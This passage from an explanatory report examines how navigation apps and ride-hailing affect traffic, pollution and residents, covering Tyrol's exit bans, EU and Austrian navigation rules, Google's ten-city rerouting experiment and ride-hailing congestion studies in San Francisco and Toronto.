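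Finally, the researchers placed a synthetic population in the villages' actual homes and assumed that each resident breathed the outdoor air there around the clock. They converted the levels of the three pollutants into points on the US air quality index, added them up, and subtracted the 34.8 points that come from background air. Background air makes up most of the total, so on the quiet day the six villages had nearly identical average scores before the subtraction and very different ones after it.

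On the busy Saturday, traffic added the most pollution per resident in Wassen, where a motorway exit leads straight into the village. Silenen and Gurtnellen came next because the cantonal road runs between their houses. Erstfeld and Göschenen had low scores on both days because most homes there are farther from the traffic. Schattdorf, the largest of the six, scored about the same on both days because residents' own trips on the weekday replaced Saturday's detour traffic. A ban on through traffic would probably help a resident of Wassen more than a resident of Schattdorf.

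These results are better for ranking villages than for estimating how polluted they are. The model assumes flat ground and no wind, although mountain breezes largely determine where pollution goes in an Alpine valley. Nobody has checked its output against independent measurements in the corridor, and Zeiter and colleagues say the absolute concentrations have no physical meaning. The researchers also treat all nitrogen oxides as nitrogen dioxide, which may overstate nitrogen dioxide at the roadside by a factor of three or four. When they corrected for this, fine particles replaced nitrogen dioxide as the largest contributor in most villages, but the order of the villages stayed the same.

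### Rerouting inside Schattdorf

Zeiter and colleagues also tested what happens when drivers already in a village look for faster streets. Every six minutes, the simulation selected a share of the vehicles and recalculated their routes around current congestion. The researchers tried shares of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percent in Schattdorf on the busy Saturday.

At 8 p.m., nitrogen dioxide at people's homes was highest without rerouting. It was lower with a rerouting share of 5 percent, and a cluster of streets in the southwest of the village was largely no longer polluted. Raising the share to 10 or 15 percent brought no further reduction, because most vehicles that had a faster alternative had already switched to it. Carbon monoxide levels hardly changed.

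The experiment was a single run in one village, and the researchers chose an hour that showed the effect clearly. The local trips are random, so another run could give a different result. The simulated vehicles also could not leave the village. The experiment therefore suggests only that spreading cars over Schattdorf's parallel streets might reduce pollution once the cars are in the village. It does not show that sending drivers off the motorway reduces pollution.

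In a village with one main road, such as Wassen, an app that recalculates a car's route will usually choose the same road again, so the queue stays in front of the same houses. To spare those residents, the app would have to keep the car on the motorway.

### Tyrol's exit bans

Tyrol's first bans began on a Thursday in June 2019, then applied every weekend from June 22 to September 14. The province closed stretches of road just beyond the motorway exits, rather than the exits themselves, so that drivers could turn back onto the motorway, according to Stol.it. The bans covered cars, trucks and motorcycles, but exempted anyone traveling to or from Innsbruck or the surrounding villages.

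There are now about 40 bans, and they also apply in winter. During the 2025–26 winter season, they covered selected roads in the districts of Kufstein, Reutte, Imst and Schwaz on weekends and holidays from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. Tyrol added bans around Innsbruck and in the Wipp Valley because of work on a Brenner motorway bridge. The summer schedule for that area, Land Tirol's *Verkehrsbeschränkende Maßnahmen an starken Reisetagen im Großraum Innsbruck / Wipptal*, started on May 1, 2026, and covers the same hours on weekends, holidays and two other busy days.

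The driver is the one who has to comply. The police stop cars to detect violations and have to distinguish local trips from through traffic, as Leonia tried to do with its yellow tags. When the Brenner route closed for a day on May 30, 2026, the municipality of Ellbögen in the Wipp Valley warned drivers that they would need to give the police credible evidence of a local destination.

Stol.it reported that police turned back about 27,000 vehicles in the first summer. By March 2026, the total for a little over a year was 1.1 million. A member of the Austrian Parliament (2026) calculated that these vehicles would form a line 8,000 kilometers long, at seven meters per car. Land Tirol (2026), the provincial government, reported that police stopped 183,200 vehicles last winter in the districts of Reutte and Imst alone, or more than 5,000 a day if the season had around 35 ban days.

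These figures are good evidence that the bans keep many cars out of villages, but they do not measure how much village traffic has fallen. A driver who tries three exits may be counted three times, and one who knows about the ban and stays on the motorway is not counted. The increase since 2019 also reflects more banned roads and a longer season. In the first year, officials reported that fewer vehicles were turned back in September than in June and said drivers had learned about the rules. That is plausible, but fewer people are also on vacation in September.

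The large numbers also suggest that many apps were still recommending closed roads, or at least not warning drivers clearly enough. If the apps had accounted for the bans, far fewer cars would have reached the police.

### What navigation services must do

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/670* (2022) addresses this problem. Since January 1, 2025, it has applied to real-time traffic information services, including navigation apps that provide live traffic data. These services must include traffic rules, restrictions, "traffic circulation plans" and temporary traffic management measures at no extra cost to users. A circulation plan is a set of permanent measures that traffic managers design to guide vehicles during recurring disruptions. For example, a plan might keep holiday traffic on the motorway past a particular village.

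The duty begins only when an authority has made the information available in machine-readable form through its national access point, a central portal for transport data. A ban that exists only on road signs and in a PDF therefore creates no obligation for Google. The regulation does not require authorities to draw up circulation plans or digitize existing rules.

The European Commission expected the new duty to give authorities a reason to digitize their rules, according to the memorandum in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 2.2.2022* (2022). The French government's draft *Décret relatif à la numérisation des données et informations de circulation* would go further by requiring traffic authorities and road managers to digitize information where necessary.

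The regulation is less clear about what a service must do with a circulation plan. It requires the service to "process and include" the plan, which could mean changing the recommended route or merely showing a notice beside it. A ban is easier to implement in software, as a rule that no route may use the road during certain hours unless the trip starts or ends nearby. The app already has the destination, so it can apply this local exemption more easily than a police officer can. If a plan only expresses a preference for the motorway, a company can more easily justify continuing to recommend routes through the village. The regulation's preamble, which does not create duties by itself, says that services should reflect the priorities of road authorities.

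Enforcement relies heavily on paperwork. National authorities may ask a company to describe its service and declare, with evidence, that it complies, and they must check some of these declarations at random. The regulation does not specifically require them to test the routes the apps recommend. Such a test would be simple, since an inspector could request a trip across Tyrol on a Saturday in August and see whether the route uses a closed road.

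Austria has added national penalties. Its lower house passed a law on March 25, 2026, and a committee of the upper house unanimously raised no objection on April 8 (Austrian Parliament, *Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr*, 2026). One member of parliament who supported the law said it would oblige navigation providers to display exit bans and respect them when planning routes (Austrian Parliament, 2026). Another member said Tyrol's parliament had asked for such a measure in 2018 (Austrian Parliament, 2026).

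The Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the government's explanatory notes to the bill, present the duty on navigation services as a restatement of the EU rule, which already applied directly in Austria. The law takes effect the day after its official publication. It puts AustriaTech, a government agency, in charge of checking compliance and raises the maximum fine to €6,000. That is a trivial sum for Google, so compliance will probably depend more on companies' wish to have accurate maps, or on bad publicity, than on the fine. AustriaTech also relies on self-declarations from the companies. The German Bundestag has a bill to implement the same EU framework.

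France began regulating route suggestions in 2022. Climate Change Laws of the World (2022), a database, lists the measure as *Decree No 2022-1119 relating to digital travel assistance services*. It accompanies a provision of France's 2021 climate law that prohibits providers of these services from offering only routes that rely heavily on secondary roads unsuited to intensive through traffic. A separate draft, the French government's *Décret relatif aux conditions d’application de l’article L.1214-8-3 du code des transports*, applies the term "digital travel assistance services" to digital services for trips by vehicle, bicycle, public transport or on foot.

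An inspector could detect a violation by requesting a trip and checking the alternatives the app offers. But the rule lets an app offer the village route as long as it also offers a suitable main road, and drivers facing a long queue on the main road will often take the village route if it is faster. No published traffic counts from 2025 or 2026 seem to show an effect of the French rule or the EU regulation.

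### Whether the traffic goes elsewhere

The main objection to exit bans is that they push cars back onto the motorway or into the next valley. Tyrol wants them back on the motorway, so it lets drivers turn around at the exits. At the Gotthard, keeping cars on the motorway would not delay tunnel-bound drivers as a group, since the tunnel limits how many cars get through. On the Brenner it does delay drivers, because the old B182 road runs beside the motorway and can carry some cars past a bottleneck.

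Residents are usually better off if the cars stay on the motorway. Zeiter and colleagues note that traffic pollution typically falls toward background levels within a few hundred meters of a road. In a narrow valley, however, some homes are that close to the motorway too, and a longer queue could make their air worse.

Displacement to other villages is a more serious problem. Land Tirol acknowledges that its traffic measures can create new detours, which may then require more exit bans. In 2026 the province extended its summer bans in the Kufstein district to the road toward Ebbs and to municipal roads in Walchsee, after conditions there worsened on peak travel days. Earlier bans elsewhere may have contributed, but so may ordinary traffic growth.

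Counts by Land Tirol at nearby stations give the average number of vehicles per day before the extension:

| Counting station | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kufstein-Ebbs | 12,864 | 12,928 | +0.5% |
| Niederndorf | 11,768 | 12,112 | +2.9% |
| Durchholzen, near Walchsee | 8,827 | 8,818 | −0.1% |
| Kössen-Ost | 3,149 | 3,300 | +4.8% |
| Niederndorf-Gasthof Sebi | 2,357 | 2,516 | +6.7% |

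Traffic on Tyrol's state roads rose 1.6 percent overall in 2025, according to Land Tirol's *Automatische Straßenverkehrszählung 2025*. It grew faster than that at three of the five stations, and more slowly or not at all at the other two. Those two are the closest to the roads that Tyrol then decided to protect, so the annual averages provide no evidence that a large amount of traffic shifted to those roads. They do not rule out a shift on a few peak weekends.

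The counts on the Brenner route are just as hard to interpret. Land Tirol reports that traffic on the B182 grew by about 3 percent in 2024, despite the bans. At Matrei it rose 3.4 percent, to about 3,980 vehicles a day. If a ban had kept 1,000 cars away from Matrei on each of 60 days, the annual average would have fallen by only about 164 vehicles a day, or 4 percent, and a year or two of normal growth could hide that drop.

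The permanent counting network has about 170 stations on state roads, according to Land Tirol. Some of the bans protect municipal roads, where these stations would not count any displaced traffic.

A better test would compare hourly traffic on ban days with traffic on similar days without a ban, when the motorway queues were about as long. It would need counters in the protected village and along the likely detours. The 2026 extension makes this possible in the Kufstein district. The 2025 counts at Ebbs and Durchholzen can serve as the baseline, and those at Kössen might show whether traffic has shifted there. Tyrol could test the navigation rules in a similar way. If the apps start following the bans, the police should have fewer cars to turn back, without any increase in traffic through the villages.

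## Google's ten-city experiment in changing the routes it recommends

Google tested changes to its route recommendations on real traffic in ten large US cities, including Atlanta, Los Angeles and Salt Lake City. Over six months, on alternating days, Google Maps steered some drivers away from congested roads, and average speeds rose slightly. Google published the results in 2026. Until then, most of the evidence on how navigation apps affect a whole city came from simulations, whose results seemed to contradict one another.

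### Simulating a city with and without an app

Google's study *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulated a day in December 2020 on 45,000 road segments in Salt Lake City. In the baseline version, vehicles followed routes taken from the location records of phone users who had agreed to share them. In the second version, some randomly chosen vehicles switched to the fastest route that Google Maps would have offered, based on simulated traffic no more than ten minutes old. The number of these vehicles matched the number of requests for directions that Google Maps received at that time of day. On average, they saved 6.5 percent of their travel time and 1.7 percent of their carbon dioxide emissions.

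Those savings are for the vehicles that followed Google's directions, so they are weak evidence of the effect on the city as a whole. Suppose 200 of 1,000 drivers use the app and each save a minute by changing roads, but the other 800 each lose 15 seconds as a result. Total driving time stays the same.

The simulation's trip times also differed from real ones by about 17 percent outside the peak and 25 percent during it, far more than the 6.5 percent saving. Some of this error cancels out because both versions share it. Some of the recorded drivers in the baseline were probably already following an app, which would make the app's benefit look smaller than it is.

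Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, counted every vehicle in the simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome mentioned in the previous section. They raised the share of drivers who follow an app from zero to 100 percent in steps of ten. The remaining drivers took a fastest route distorted by random errors, to imitate people's imperfect knowledge of the roads.

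As more drivers used a navigation app, the number of road segments used by at least one vehicle rose slightly, then fell once the share of app users passed a threshold between 25 and 50 percent. When everyone used an app, the number was lower than when no one did, by 12 to 14 percent in Florence, 10 to 14 percent in Rome and 4 to 7 percent in Milan. Different apps gave similar advice, so having several of them made little difference.

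The effect on emissions varied more. In heavy traffic in Rome, Google Maps reduced emissions most when 40 percent of drivers used it. With much wider use, emissions were 2.2 percent higher than without any app, and for Bing Maps the increase was 9.1 percent. In Milan, emissions were 19 to 22 percent lower when everyone used Google Maps or one of TomTom's services. TomTom's "eco" option, which takes fuel into account, showed much the same pattern as the ordinary apps, perhaps because a route that saves fuel for one driver can stop doing so once thousands of others take it.

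Using a simple grid of streets, Cornacchia and colleagues found that concentrating traffic was a problem only when the cars on popular roads got in each other's way. With a single stream of cars crossing the grid, emissions kept falling as app use spread, even though the cars used fewer streets. When a second stream crossed the first, the fastest routes met in the middle and the reduction in emissions leveled off.

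The Google study and the Italian one can therefore both be right. The Salt Lake City figures cover app users in light pandemic traffic, at the level of app use at the time. The Italian simulations also showed savings in most cases when traffic was light or few drivers used an app. The drawbacks appeared when most drivers on crowded roads followed similar advice.

The Italian simulations may exaggerate those drawbacks because they left out live traffic data, so cars kept entering jams that the recommendations had caused. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022) concludes that live routing spread congestion through the road network during the 2010s. Cornacchia and colleagues, however, expect that continual feedback between apps and traffic would make the concentration worse. Live data does not seem to remove the limit on how much an app can help. *Impact of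 navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics on a transportation network* (2024) reports that traffic flows best when 30 to 60 percent of users follow live routes.

### Making congested roads look slower

Google's experiment appeared in the journal Nature Cities as *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, a post on Google's research site, explain how it worked. In each city, the researchers selected about 100 road segments that were regularly congested or had very heavy traffic at peak times. They then raised the cost that the routing program assigned to those segments. In simplified form, the program looked for the route with the lowest value of

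Σ t(s) + Σ p(s)

where t(s) is the travel time on segment s and p(s) is the added cost, which is zero except on the selected segments.

For example, suppose a highway route takes 20 minutes and includes one selected segment with a one-minute penalty. The program treats it as a 21-minute route and recommends an alternative that takes 20.5 minutes. If the best alternative took 24 minutes, the driver would stay on the highway. The penalty therefore affects only drivers who have a reasonable alternative. Google also made the program favor alternatives with similar types of road, which should have kept many highway drivers off residential streets.

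Google recommended a different route for fewer than 2 percent of the trips it observed. A single company can run such a test because, as UC ITS's *Spatio-temporal Road Charge* points out, a few firms now provide driving directions to most of the US population.

The standard test of an app change, which gives it to randomly chosen users and compares them with everyone else, would have been misleading here. In the example, the diverted driver loses 30 seconds, while drivers who stay on the highway gain a little because there is one fewer car. The test would therefore make the change look harmful even if it reduced total driving time.

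Google instead used a switchback experiment, running the changed program across a whole city one day and the ordinary one the next. Because it compared whole days, the experiment included the effects on drivers who did not use Google Maps. If the programs alternated strictly, each day of the week fell equally often into both groups, because a week has an odd number of days. Six months gives about 90 days of each kind per city, enough to average out most effects of weather, crashes and sports events.

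The researchers analyzed the data with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates an effect for every city and hour but assumes that these effects are related. In the simplest model of this kind, the estimate for one city is

w × (the city's own result) + (1 − w) × (the average of all cities), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is how much the true effects vary between cities, and σ² is the random noise in the city's own result. If the two are equal, and a city's measured gain is 4 percent and the average is 2 percent, the model's estimate is 3 percent. This keeps a few unusually good days from looking like a large effect. It may also make a city where the change did harm look more like the others than it was.

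### Faster by a few seconds

Speeds on the selected segments rose by about 2 percent, and vehicles' fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5 to 1 percent. Across all affected segments, including those that gained traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 percent overall and 0.5 percent during the morning and afternoon peaks. Arora and Kreidieh describe the improvements as statistically significant.

An individual driver would hardly notice the gain, since 0.35 percent of a half-hour drive is about six seconds. If a million people each spent half an hour a day on the affected roads, they would save about 1,750 hours a day in total. This is a respectable result from changing so few trips, since even the system optimum would typically save only a few percent. It is also consistent with *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, in which Çolak, Lima and González found that a central routing system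 can save drivers a significant amount of time by giving only moderate weight to the common good.

The 0.5 to 1 percent reduction in fuel consumption applies to the selected segments, not to a city's total emissions. It is also a reduction in the rate of consumption, so a diverted driver whose new route is 3 percent longer will burn more fuel in total unless the rate falls by about as much. Arora and Kreidieh extrapolate from the experiment to estimate potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per city per year, which depend on the gains lasting.

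### The people beside the other roads

In Atlanta, the diverted traffic moved from the central highway onto a larger number of road segments, mostly around the edge of the region, and each gained relatively few cars. Google's post describes this as a benefit to the whole system because traffic there kept moving well. The post mentions no measurements of noise, crashes or air quality for the people who live beside these roads.

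In the earlier example of a village and a highway, suppose an app company moves 60 of the 3,000 cars an hour, or 2 percent, from the highway to the village street. The highway trip becomes about 1 percent faster and total driving time falls by 0.3 percent, which is close to what Google measured. But traffic on the village street grows by 9 percent, because the street had far fewer cars to begin with. Drivers save about 246 minutes an hour in total, or 4.1 minutes for each diverted car. If each diverted car does residents more than 4.1 minutes' worth of harm, the change makes society worse off.

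Google's preference for similar types of road would probably have ruled out that detour. But even among main roads, rerouting can harm residents out of proportion to the number of cars moved. For vehicles of the same kind travelling at the same speed, the noise level in decibels changes by ten times the logarithm of the ratio of traffic volumes. Moving 30 cars an hour from a highway with 3,000 to a street with 30 therefore makes the street 3 decibels louder and the highway only 0.04 decibels quieter, a change that nobody near the highway would hear.

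Spreading traffic can also help residents. Cornacchia and colleagues point out that people who live near highways and major arterial roads bear more of the pollution and noise when apps concentrate traffic there. If many people live beside Atlanta's central highway and few live beside the outer roads, the experiment may have reduced the total exhaust that residents breathed. Google could estimate this from the change in traffic on each segment, using a method like the one Zeiter and colleagues used in Uri.

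Smith (2026) objects in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* that Google gave some drivers slower routes without their agreement. Google did not say in its post whether it had informed drivers or city governments. Cornacchia and colleagues had argued that large experiments on real roads would require drivers' explicit consent and coordination with the city.

The case for asking drivers is modest. They lost little time because the routes had similar travel times, and most people do not expect an app to explain how it chooses. Still, someone who asks for the fastest route can reasonably complain if the app knowingly recommends another one to help other people. The case for telling cities is stronger, because residents beside the alternative roads could not opt out by deleting the app, and only a city government could have represented them.

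Telling cities the schedule would also have made the experiment more useful, because they could have compared their own traffic counts, noise readings and crash records on the two kinds of day. Google could still publish the dates and selected segments so that cities could make this comparison with any records they kept.

### More driving on faster roads

When driving gets faster, some people drive more. They may take trips they would otherwise have skipped, travel at the peak instead of avoiding it, or stop taking the train. This effect, called induced demand, uses up part of the time that a traffic improvement saves. The extra trips benefit the people who make them but add noise and pollution for everyone along the road.

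A small amount of induced demand would cancel the fuel savings in Google's experiment. Vehicles on the selected segments burned fuel at a rate 0.5 to 1 percent lower, so a traffic increase of about the same size would return total fuel use there to its original level. It is uncertain whether a 2 percent speed gain on a few roads would attract that much traffic. Most drivers would not notice saving six seconds, but they might respond if Google applied the method to many more trips and the time savings grew.

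A switchback experiment is poorly suited to detecting induced demand. Drivers could not tell which days had the change, so anyone who started driving more because traffic had improved would probably have done so on both kinds of day, and the extra trips would cancel out in the comparison. People also take years to respond fully, for instance by moving farther from work. To measure induced demand, Google would have to leave the change on for a year or more in some cities and compare them with similar cities that kept the ordinary program.

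The same problem affects drivers' route choices. A driver who learned a good alternative route on a day with the changed program might use it again the next day. That would make the two kinds of day more alike, so the experiment would understate the effect of the change.

### Scenic, safe and healthy routes

Google's experiment changed the routing objective in order to reduce congestion. Other objectives would send traffic past different people. Johnson, Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Beautiful…but at What Cost?*, compared ordinary fastest routes with scenic, safe and simple ones in San Francisco, New York, London and Manila, using about 5,000 random pairs of start and end points in each city and real taxi trips in San Francisco and New York.

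For the scenic version, the program generated up to 1,000 of the fastest routes for a trip and picked the one that passed through the most attractive areas, judging by the words people used in photo tags and tweets. This moved traffic from highways to roads around parks, along waterfronts and in popular shopping districts. In San Francisco, the share of travel time spent on highways fell by about 70 percent. Drivers on scenic routes also spent 25 to 50 percent more of their time on slow local roads, and a trip of 10 or 11 kilometers had four or five extra turns.

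The safe version was modeled on a Waze feature that lets drivers in Rio de Janeiro avoid high-crime areas. The program blocked the tenth of census tracts with the most crime for their size, except for highways running through them. Traffic shifted to highways and to streets just outside the blocked areas. Only New York and San Francisco had suitable crime data, and the researchers also compared household incomes in those two cities:

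| Trips | Scenic: areas gaining traffic | Scenic: areas losing traffic | Safe: areas gaining traffic | Safe: areas losing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, random | $56,885 | $55,902 | $59,110 | $60,338 |
| New York, taxi | $91,737 | $88,209 | $91,870 | $98,779 |
| San Francisco, random | $93,579 | $99,039 | $87,352 | $72,566 |
| San Francisco, taxi | $97,639 | $92,135 | $76,660 | $59,279 |

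Safe routing moved traffic toward richer areas in San Francisco and, for taxi trips, toward poorer ones in New York. Scenic routing in San Francisco moved taxi trips toward richer areas and random trips toward poorer ones. So which areas get the traffic depends on the routing objective, on where the parks, highways and high-crime areas are, and on which trips people make.

Losing traffic is not always a benefit, either. In San Francisco, safe routing diverted the most traffic from the Tenderloin, a poorer neighborhood near downtown. Residents might enjoy quieter streets, but shops could lose passing customers, and avoiding a place may reinforce its bad reputation. Johnson and colleagues suggest that an app could avoid such areas when traffic is light and favor them when it is heavy.

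Their results are for routes and don't account for how cars slow each other down. They do show that judging a new objective by travel time alone can be misleading. On longer trips, the extra time for a scenic route is a smaller share of the total, but the extra turns and the use of smaller roads remain. The researchers also checked Google Maps and MapQuest, which both seemed to favor simpler routes over the very fastest. Neither appeared to avoid particular neighborhoods. Google's users were therefore not always getting the fastest route even before the ten-city experiment.

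Routes that protect drivers' health can conflict with residents' interests even more directly. *Modeling the Travel Time-Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice*, the study of New York City mentioned earlier, gives each road segment the cost

t × (1 − α + α × A)

where t is travel time, A is the concentration of fine particles from traffic, and α is the weight on the traveler's exposure. With α at zero, the program finds the fastest route. With α at one, it finds the route on which the traveler is exposed to the least pollution. If a highway takes 10 minutes at a concentration of 0.4 and local streets take 13 minutes at 0.2, the exposures are 4 and 2.6, so the program chooses the local streets.

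In New York, the fastest routes mainly used highways, while the healthier ones favored local streets. Traffic pollution on parallel streets in Manhattan can differ by a factor of two or more, so a short detour can substantially reduce a traveler's exposure. But the local streets are cleaner largely because fewer cars use them. Each driver who switches to them breathes less exhaust but exposes residents, who may be home all day, to more. The study assumes that pollution and travel times stay the same when drivers change routes, which is reasonable for a few drivers but not for a large share of the city.

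To protect residents, a routing program would have to weight each road segment by the exhaust a car emits there and the number of people nearby who would breathe it. Google's experiment suggests that this is technically manageable, since the company could penalize segments beside homes and schools as it did congested ones. Choosing the size of the penalty would be harder, because it determines how much longer drivers must travel to spare residents the exhaust.

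## Ride-hailing and congestion in San Francisco and New York

Ride-hailing passengers may cancel or switch to a rival's app if they wait too long, so companies such as Uber and Lyft want empty cars close to wherever the next request comes from. Those cars take up road and curb space. Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* that Uber and Lyft caused most of the growth in San Francisco's traffic delays between 2010 and 2016. Since 2019, New York has tried to make the companies pay for drivers' idle time, with mixed results.

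### Why short waits need idle cars

Ride-hail drivers are deadheading when they drive without a passenger, whether they are circling while they wait for a request, moving to a busier area or heading for a pickup. Researchers who measure deadheading in hours rather than miles usually include time spent parked and waiting.

Suppose idle cars are scattered at random, with an average of ρ cars per square kilometer. The chance that there is no car within r kilometers of a passenger is e^(−πρr²). Adding up that chance over all distances gives the expected straight-line distance to the nearest car:

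∫₀^∞ e^(−πρr²) dr = 1/(2√ρ)

With 4 idle cars per square kilometer, the nearest is 250 meters from a passenger on average. With 16, it is 125 meters away, so halving the distance takes four times as many cars. In a district of 20 square kilometers, a company would need 320 idle cars instead of 80. At 15 km/h, the extra 240 cars would save the average passenger 30 seconds of waiting.

Real pickups are longer, by about a quarter on a regular grid of streets. Drivers also gather near stations and bars instead of spreading out at random. But each halving of the pickup distance still takes four times as many cars.

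Having too few idle cars also causes deadheading, because each car then has to drive farther to its next passenger. Even a company that wanted to minimize empty driving would keep some cars waiting, preferably parked. A company will keep more than that if waiting cars cost it nothing.

Extra drivers cost a ride-hailing company very little when it pays them only per trip. Suppose passengers take 1,000 trips an hour and the driver gets $15 for each. With 750 drivers, the average driver earns $20 an hour. If the company signs up another 250, passengers wait less, but average earnings fall to $15 an hour. The company pays drivers $15,000 an hour in both cases. Drivers bear the cost of the shorter waits, and the extra cars slow other road users if they circulate or block a lane.

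### San Francisco with and without Uber and Lyft

Erhardt and colleagues had no trip records from the companies, so they inferred trips from data scraped from the two apps' programming interfaces. The data gave the position of every available car at five-second intervals for six weeks in fall 2016. A car disappeared from the data when its driver accepted a ride and reappeared after the drop-off. The researchers inferred a trip between those two points and assigned it to the shortest route in congested traffic. They also removed duplicates, since many drivers run both apps.

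Ride-hailing accounted for 15 percent of vehicle trips within San Francisco, 12 times as many as taxis. Ride-hail cars carried no passengers for about 20 percent of their miles. That figure excludes some of the drivers' travel to and from work, and 70 percent of them lived outside the city.

Traffic had slowed considerably since 2010, according to GPS speed data, but the city had also grown, from 805,000 to 876,000 residents and from 545,000 to 703,000 jobs. To separate the effect of ride-hailing from that of growth, the researchers estimated what traffic in 2016 would have been without Uber and Lyft. They used SF-CHAMP, a computer model that simulates the daily travel of about 7.5 million Bay Area residents, in a version that was calibrated to 2010 and contained no ride-hailing. They ran it with the population, jobs and roads of 2016 to estimate how much traffic those changes alone would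 have produced.

The next step was to compare this predicted traffic with observed travel times. An extra car slows a crowded road more than an empty one, so the researchers converted each travel time into the volume of traffic that would normally cause it:

V = C × ((T/T₀ − 1)/α)^(1/β)

T is the observed travel time, T₀ is the travel time on a free-flowing road, C is the road's capacity, and α and β describe how quickly traffic slows as the road fills. With the common textbook values of α = 0.15 and β = 4, a trip takes 15 percent longer than in free-flowing traffic when the road is at capacity, and 31 percent longer when it is 20 percent over capacity.

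Finally, for each of about 7,000 combinations of road segment and time of day, the researchers related the change in implied traffic since 2010 to the change that SF-CHAMP predicted, the number of ride-hail vehicles, and the number of pickups and drop-offs. Comparing each segment with itself removed the effect of permanent features, such as a busy crosswalk.

Each ride-hail vehicle on a road replaced about 0.31 other vehicles, so it added a net 0.69. Out of every 100 ride-hail miles, roughly 31 therefore replaced other driving and 69 were additional. If 20 of those 69 were empty, the other 49 carried passengers who would otherwise have taken transit, walked, cycled or stayed home. Eliminating the empty miles would then have removed less than a third of the added traffic.

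Stops at the curb also added to congestion. Getting into or out of a car takes about a minute, but each stop disrupted the curb lane for an average of 145 seconds on major arterial roads and 79 seconds on minor ones, because traffic needs time to recover after the car leaves.

Erhardt and colleagues then used these estimates to calculate conditions on an average weekday:

| | 2010 | 2016 without Uber and Lyft | 2016 with Uber and Lyft |
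|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | 4.92 million | 5.28 million | 5.56 million |
| Hours of delay | 64,863 | 79,449 (+22%) | 105,377 (+62%) |
| Average speed (mph) | 24.0 | 22.9 | 20.9 |
| Minutes to allow for a trip that takes 10 in free-flowing traffic* | 18.3 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

*To arrive on time 80 percent of the time.

Ride-hailing added 5 percent to the miles driven but 33 percent to the hours of delay, largely because it was concentrated on downtown streets that were already crowded. The effect was largest in the evening. In the morning and afternoon peaks, delay rose by about 50 percent, when it would have risen by about 20 percent without ride-hailing.

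The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *TNCs and Congestion* (2018), published a year earlier and based on the same research, attributes 51 percent of the increase in delay to ride-hailing, while the figures in the table imply 64 percent. One possible reason is that delay grows faster than traffic, so each cause's share depends on which one the researchers remove first. Both publications attribute about a quarter of all delay in 2016 to ride-hailing. The 2018 report puts ride-hailing's share at 36 percent in the downtown core.

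### Objections and results from other cities

Uber's representatives suggested that freight deliveries or tourism had caused the extra congestion. Tourism is an unlikely explanation. Visitor numbers grew by 22 percent, but Erhardt and colleagues calculated that this would add at most 1 percent to trips within the city, many of them on foot or by transit.

Deliveries are harder to rule out as a cause of the added delay. The traffic model accounted for trucking growing with the number of jobs, but not for a large shift to online shopping, and the researchers had no data on commercial vehicles to test for one. They pointed out that another cause could explain their result only if it grew on the same streets and at the same hours as ride-hailing. Delivery vans stopping downtown might partly fit that pattern. If so, the study's estimate of the delay caused by Uber and Lyft would include some caused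 by delivery vans.

Three of the study's six authors worked for the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), which mentioned a planned ballot measure to tax ride-hail trips when it announced the paper. The processed data are public, so others can check the analysis.

Other researchers reached conflicting conclusions. Li, Hong and Zhang concluded in 2016 that Uber's arrival reduced congestion in US urban areas. They used annual averages for whole metropolitan areas and recorded only whether Uber was present, so a city with a few Uber drivers counted the same as one with thousands. New York's city government concluded in 2016 that ride-hailing had not driven the recent slowdown in traffic there, because it mostly replaced taxi trips. A year later, the consultant Bruce Schaller concluded that ride-hailing had increased congestion there.

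Daniel Vignon, a transportation researcher at New York University, said in NYU Tandon's *NYC's ride-hailing fee failed to ease Manhattan traffic* that taxis and ride-hailing were "not the major contributors" to congestion. He said travel speeds fell by 2 to 8 percent in most cities after Uber or Lyft arrived. In the San Francisco estimates, speeds were about 9 percent lower with the services than without them. That is only slightly above Vignon's range, and a large effect is more likely in a dense city like San Francisco.

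Ride-hailing could reduce traffic if passengers shared cars. In a simulation of Lisbon, the benefits were large, but everyone took part and one optimizer controlled the whole system. In New York, shared rides with the large companies have fallen by about 95 percent since February 2019, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025).

The effect on public transit is also disputed. Surveys cited by Erhardt and colleagues found that 43 to 61 percent of ride-hail trips replaced transit, walking or cycling, or would not otherwise have happened. Feigon and Murphy argued that ride-hailing complements transit, since people use it most in the evenings and on weekends, when buses and trains are less frequent. But people also used it heavily at peak hours. In San Francisco, rail ridership grew substantially between 2010 and 2016 while bus ridership did not, which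 fits the idea that ride-hailing brings riders to trains and takes them from buses.

Ride-hailing could increase or reduce crashes. More driving means more chances to hit someone, but some people who would have driven drunk take an Uber instead. US studies have reached opposite conclusions about which effect is larger.

### Empty cars in Toronto

All of this evidence predates the pandemic, which changed when and how often people commute, and comes from a period when ride-hailing was growing quickly. Schaller later analyzed several US cities and found that deadheading made up as much as 48 percent of drivers' mileage in some of them (summarized in Brasuell 2021, *Ride-Hailing Drastically Increases Vehicle Miles Traveled*).

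The best recent figures come from Toronto, which publishes data on ride-hail trips and drivers' hours. *How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading?* (Young, Allen and Wang, 2026) covers 2020 to 2025 and finds that by 2025, ride-hail vehicles drove more than 3 million kilometers a day in the city, about a third of it with no passenger. Some ride-hail passengers would otherwise have driven their own cars and looked for parking, but most estimates put parking searches at only 5 to 6 percent of vehicle trips.

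Deadheading rose from 36.3 percent of drivers' time on the apps in 2022 to about 48 percent in 2025. The share of time is higher than the share of distance because waiting cars are often parked or moving slowly. Toronto's drivers earned money only during trips and, at a lower rate, while waiting at a pickup point, so their paid time fell from about 38 minutes of every hour to 31. The study measures empty driving but not how much it delayed other traffic, so it can't replace the San Francisco estimate.

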